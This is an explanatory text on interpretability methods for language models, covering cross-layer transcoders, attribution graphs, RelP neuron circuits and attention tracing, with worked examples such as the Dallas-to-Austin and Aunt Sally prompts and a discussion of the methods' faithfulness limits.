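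Transcoders can also give a shorter description of a layer than neurons do. To complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to favor numbers above 37, and it relies heavily on one late feed-forward layer. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the features or neurons whose activations varied most across such prompts, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features preserved the behavior better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it promoted all the years equally. Even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original layer.

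### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Several layers in a row often strengthen the same concept, which makes circuits long. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate value for that layer and for every later one. The output it predicts for the feed-forward layer in layer ℓ is

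ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m≤ℓ} a_m W_dec(m→ℓ),

where a_m lists the activations of the features that read at layer m, and the rows of W_dec(m→ℓ) are their values for layer ℓ. The team at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The largest had 30 million features.

To explain a single prediction, they build what they call a local replacement model. They first substitute the transcoder's predictions for the outputs of the feed-forward layers. They then add an error term at each layer and position to make up the difference from the real output. Finally, they fix the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their actual values for that prompt. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model, and the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

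h_t = Σₛ aₛ w_{s→t}.

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to feature t, summed over all routes through attention and the residual stream. Token embeddings and error terms contribute in the same way. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows running from the tokens to the logits. For example, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive an input of 5, with 3 from Texas features, 1.5 from features about capitals and 0.5 from error terms.

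The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Removing the least influential nodes usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, so a diagram with a few boxes leaves out most of what the method found.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph for its answer, "Austin", Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

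Token attribution would miss the Texas step. "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so it can't receive a score, and any credit that passes through the Texas features goes back to "Dallas" and the other words that activated them. Two invented models show the difficulty:

| Contribution to the logit of "Austin" | Mostly two steps | Mostly shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| From "Dallas" through Texas features | 6 | 1 |
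| From "Dallas" by other routes | 1 | 6 |
| Total score for "Dallas" | 7 | 7 |

To test whether Haiku uses Texas as a step, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-promoting features largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the active California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on those California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin would not by itself explain that answer.

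A model can also use several routes to recall a fact that needs only one step. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In its graph, "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities lead to basketball features. Suppressing either route weakened the answer much more than it affected the other route. This resembles the earlier account of recall in GPT-2 XL, where the subject and the relation contribute separately, but the graph also identifies the units on each route.

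Some calculations, such as addition, need an intermediate step. Suppose attention has brought two numbers to the same position, and a feature's input is the sum of one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If the feature activates whenever its input is positive, it can't respond only to pairs that sum to 5. Its inputs for (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same total as its inputs for (1, 3) and (2, 4), so if the first two are positive, at least one of the others must be too.

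In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, features for particular combinations of digits provide the missing step. One group responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and activates features for sums ending in 5. A parallel route estimates the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the correct tens digit. As with the arithmetic neurons in the Llama 3 models, the answer comes from combining several simple patterns.

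These examples are successes that the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Ameisen and colleagues noted that ordinary neurons could serve as the nodes of such a graph. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this option in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons with RelP, which multiplies a neuron's change in activation by a gradient:

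RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v.

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the prompt, v(x′) is its activation on a comparison prompt, and m is the output to explain. For the prompt "The parents" and the comparison prompt "The parent", m could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If a neuron has activations of 2 and −1 on these prompts and the gradient is 0.1, its score is 0.3. Without a comparison prompt, v(x′) is zero.

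RelP takes the gradient after simplifying the model's nonlinear steps:

| Step | Treatment in RelP |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the divisor fixed |
| SiLU in the gate | Use a straight line through the origin |
| Product of gate match and key match | Give half of the credit to each |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed |

These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, but are applied to neurons instead of tokens. They score every neuron in one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten passes in the same experiments.

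To test the scores, Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form survived:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

The full model scores 1, and a model with every neuron replaced by its average scores 0. One test keeps the circuit and removes everything else. The other does the reverse, which should leave a score near 0. About 100 of the model's more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons were enough to control the verb form, and with about 200, both tests gave nearly perfect results.

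The test mainly isolates the neurons that distinguish singular from plural, because an average activation preserves whatever a neuron does on all of these sentences. Attention also stays in place to carry information about the subject to the end of the sentence. The small number therefore doesn't mean that 100 neurons do everything needed to produce a verb. The connections are also much more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

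Earlier comparisons found that circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of units. The earlier work used the entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Using the neurons' activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Sparse autoencoder features still had a slight advantage when the researchers scored units with integrated gradients, but not when they used RelP.

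Ameisen and colleagues reported that learned features clearly outperformed neurons. But they compared cross-layer transcoders with neurons selected by activation size, and a strongly active neuron may have little effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect but compared them with sparse autoencoders. Neither group compared cross-layer transcoders with neurons chosen by RelP. That comparison would be the most useful test for choosing between the two kinds of graph.

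### Steering the neurons for Texas

Arora and colleagues also traced the city question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 questions about different cities. For Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high scores and selected by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups. Four represented the ideas of a capital, a state, Dallas and Texas, and the other two promoted capitals in general and Austin in particular. The same categories had appeared in Haiku, although the units there were of a different kind. But the researchers already knew these categories when they chose the neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than a blind identification would be.

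The steering tests are more convincing. The team multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", they found a factor that changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. Suppressing the two neurons labeled Texas, for instance, led the model to name other state capitals.

One neuron in layer 23 mattered across the whole dataset. According to its description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the questions by changing only this neuron's activation. Since the questions don't name the state, this is good evidence that the model had retrieved it before producing the capital. It doesn't suggest that the neuron stores all these capitals, because a single value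 vector can promote capitals over states in general while other neurons determine which capital the model names.

### Errors in the substitute network

A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and left out the error terms, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

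Error terms make the local replacement model exact, but they don't explain anything. They have no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters with two scores. Completeness, in their sense, is the share of the input to influential nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that they can trace all the way back to the tokens:

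| Transcoders with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |

In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

Circuits made of neurons avoid this problem because they use the model's own units. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The circuit for the Dallas question uses 257 neurons to explain a one-word answer, and the diagram shows only 23 of them.

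### Whether the substitute uses the same mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error could reach the right output by steps that the model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are useful for finding likely mechanisms, but they don't reliably predict what a change will do many layers later.

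The sparsity penalty used to train cross-layer transcoders can also lead them to skip steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty on a feature grows with its activation times the length of all its values concatenated into one vector. If every activation is 1, one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two features that each write one such vector have a total of 2. Training can therefore favor one early feature that supplies both an intermediate result and the final one, even if the model uses the first to compute the second.

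*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small model that computes a known logical function. The transcoder reproduced the model's behavior but represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer and separate transcoders sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behavior. So a shortcut in the graph for the Dallas question could partly be an artifact of the transcoder. The Sacramento result is evidence that Haiku itself uses the two-step route, but it doesn't show how much the model also relies on a shortcut.

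Researchers had already studied how GPT-2 Small performs the greater-than task, so learned features can be checked against a known mechanism. Certain neurons promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier years, so their effect shifts with the prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features trained on this model. One of the most influential features fired before large years in varied texts, but it promoted much the same large numbers whatever year was in the prompt, and could favor 62 even after 90. Other features worked only for a narrow range of years. The transcoder's features were interpretable, but they divided up the calculation differently from the neurons.

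The best answer to these doubts is to intervene on the original model, as the teams did for Dallas. Even then, some results are less informative than they look, because the method Lindsey and colleagues used to suppress features guarantees that effects on features before a certain layer will agree with the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output. Neuron circuits need these tests too, because RelP's simplified gradient can misjudge a neuron's effect even though the neuron is part of the original model.

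### Explaining where attention looks

All these methods hold attention weights fixed. An attribution graph traces the feed-forward layers, which attention maps omit, but it doesn't explain why attention moved information from one position to another. RelP has the same gap, as does *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies transcoder graphs to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

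Sometimes this leaves out the main part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph traced this output to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model had picked out that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model had identified option B as correct.

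Ameisen and colleagues defend fixed attention weights as a way to divide the problem in two, so that researchers can first trace what attention moves and then ask why it moves it. In a follow-up, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up the second question. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is, apart from a constant scale, the product of the vector at the attending position, a weight matrix M and the vector at the other position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

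score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ M wⱼᵀ) + terms for offsets and errors.

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the two positions, and uᵢ and wⱼ are their directions. If the activations are 2 and 3 and uᵢ M wⱼᵀ is 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, so they know which scores need explaining.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic names for an aunt instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Moving these features to a different option changed the model's choice, but error terms hid much of how the model had computed them.

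One limitation of the method is that the number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, so each arrow spans only one layer. But the arrows then pass through the original nonlinear feed-forward layers, so a connection may hold only for the prompt being studied, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. Splitting the scores also doesn't fully explain the attention weights, because the softmax normalizes scores across positions, and a position can gain weight when another one's score falls.

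Other researchers are looking for better units for attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the shared query-key space into a few interpretable parts and found that attention scores are high when matching features align in them. A team at Fudan University combined transcoders with an interpretable replacement for attention, so the graph has nodes for both feed-forward and attention layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

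Tracing attention can also change our understanding of where a model uses its knowledge. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected it to retrieve the banana's color and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Earlier feed-forward layers may have added information about color to the vector at "banana", but the comparison that determined the answer took place in the attention scores. A graph with fixed attention weights doesn't show how those scores were computed.
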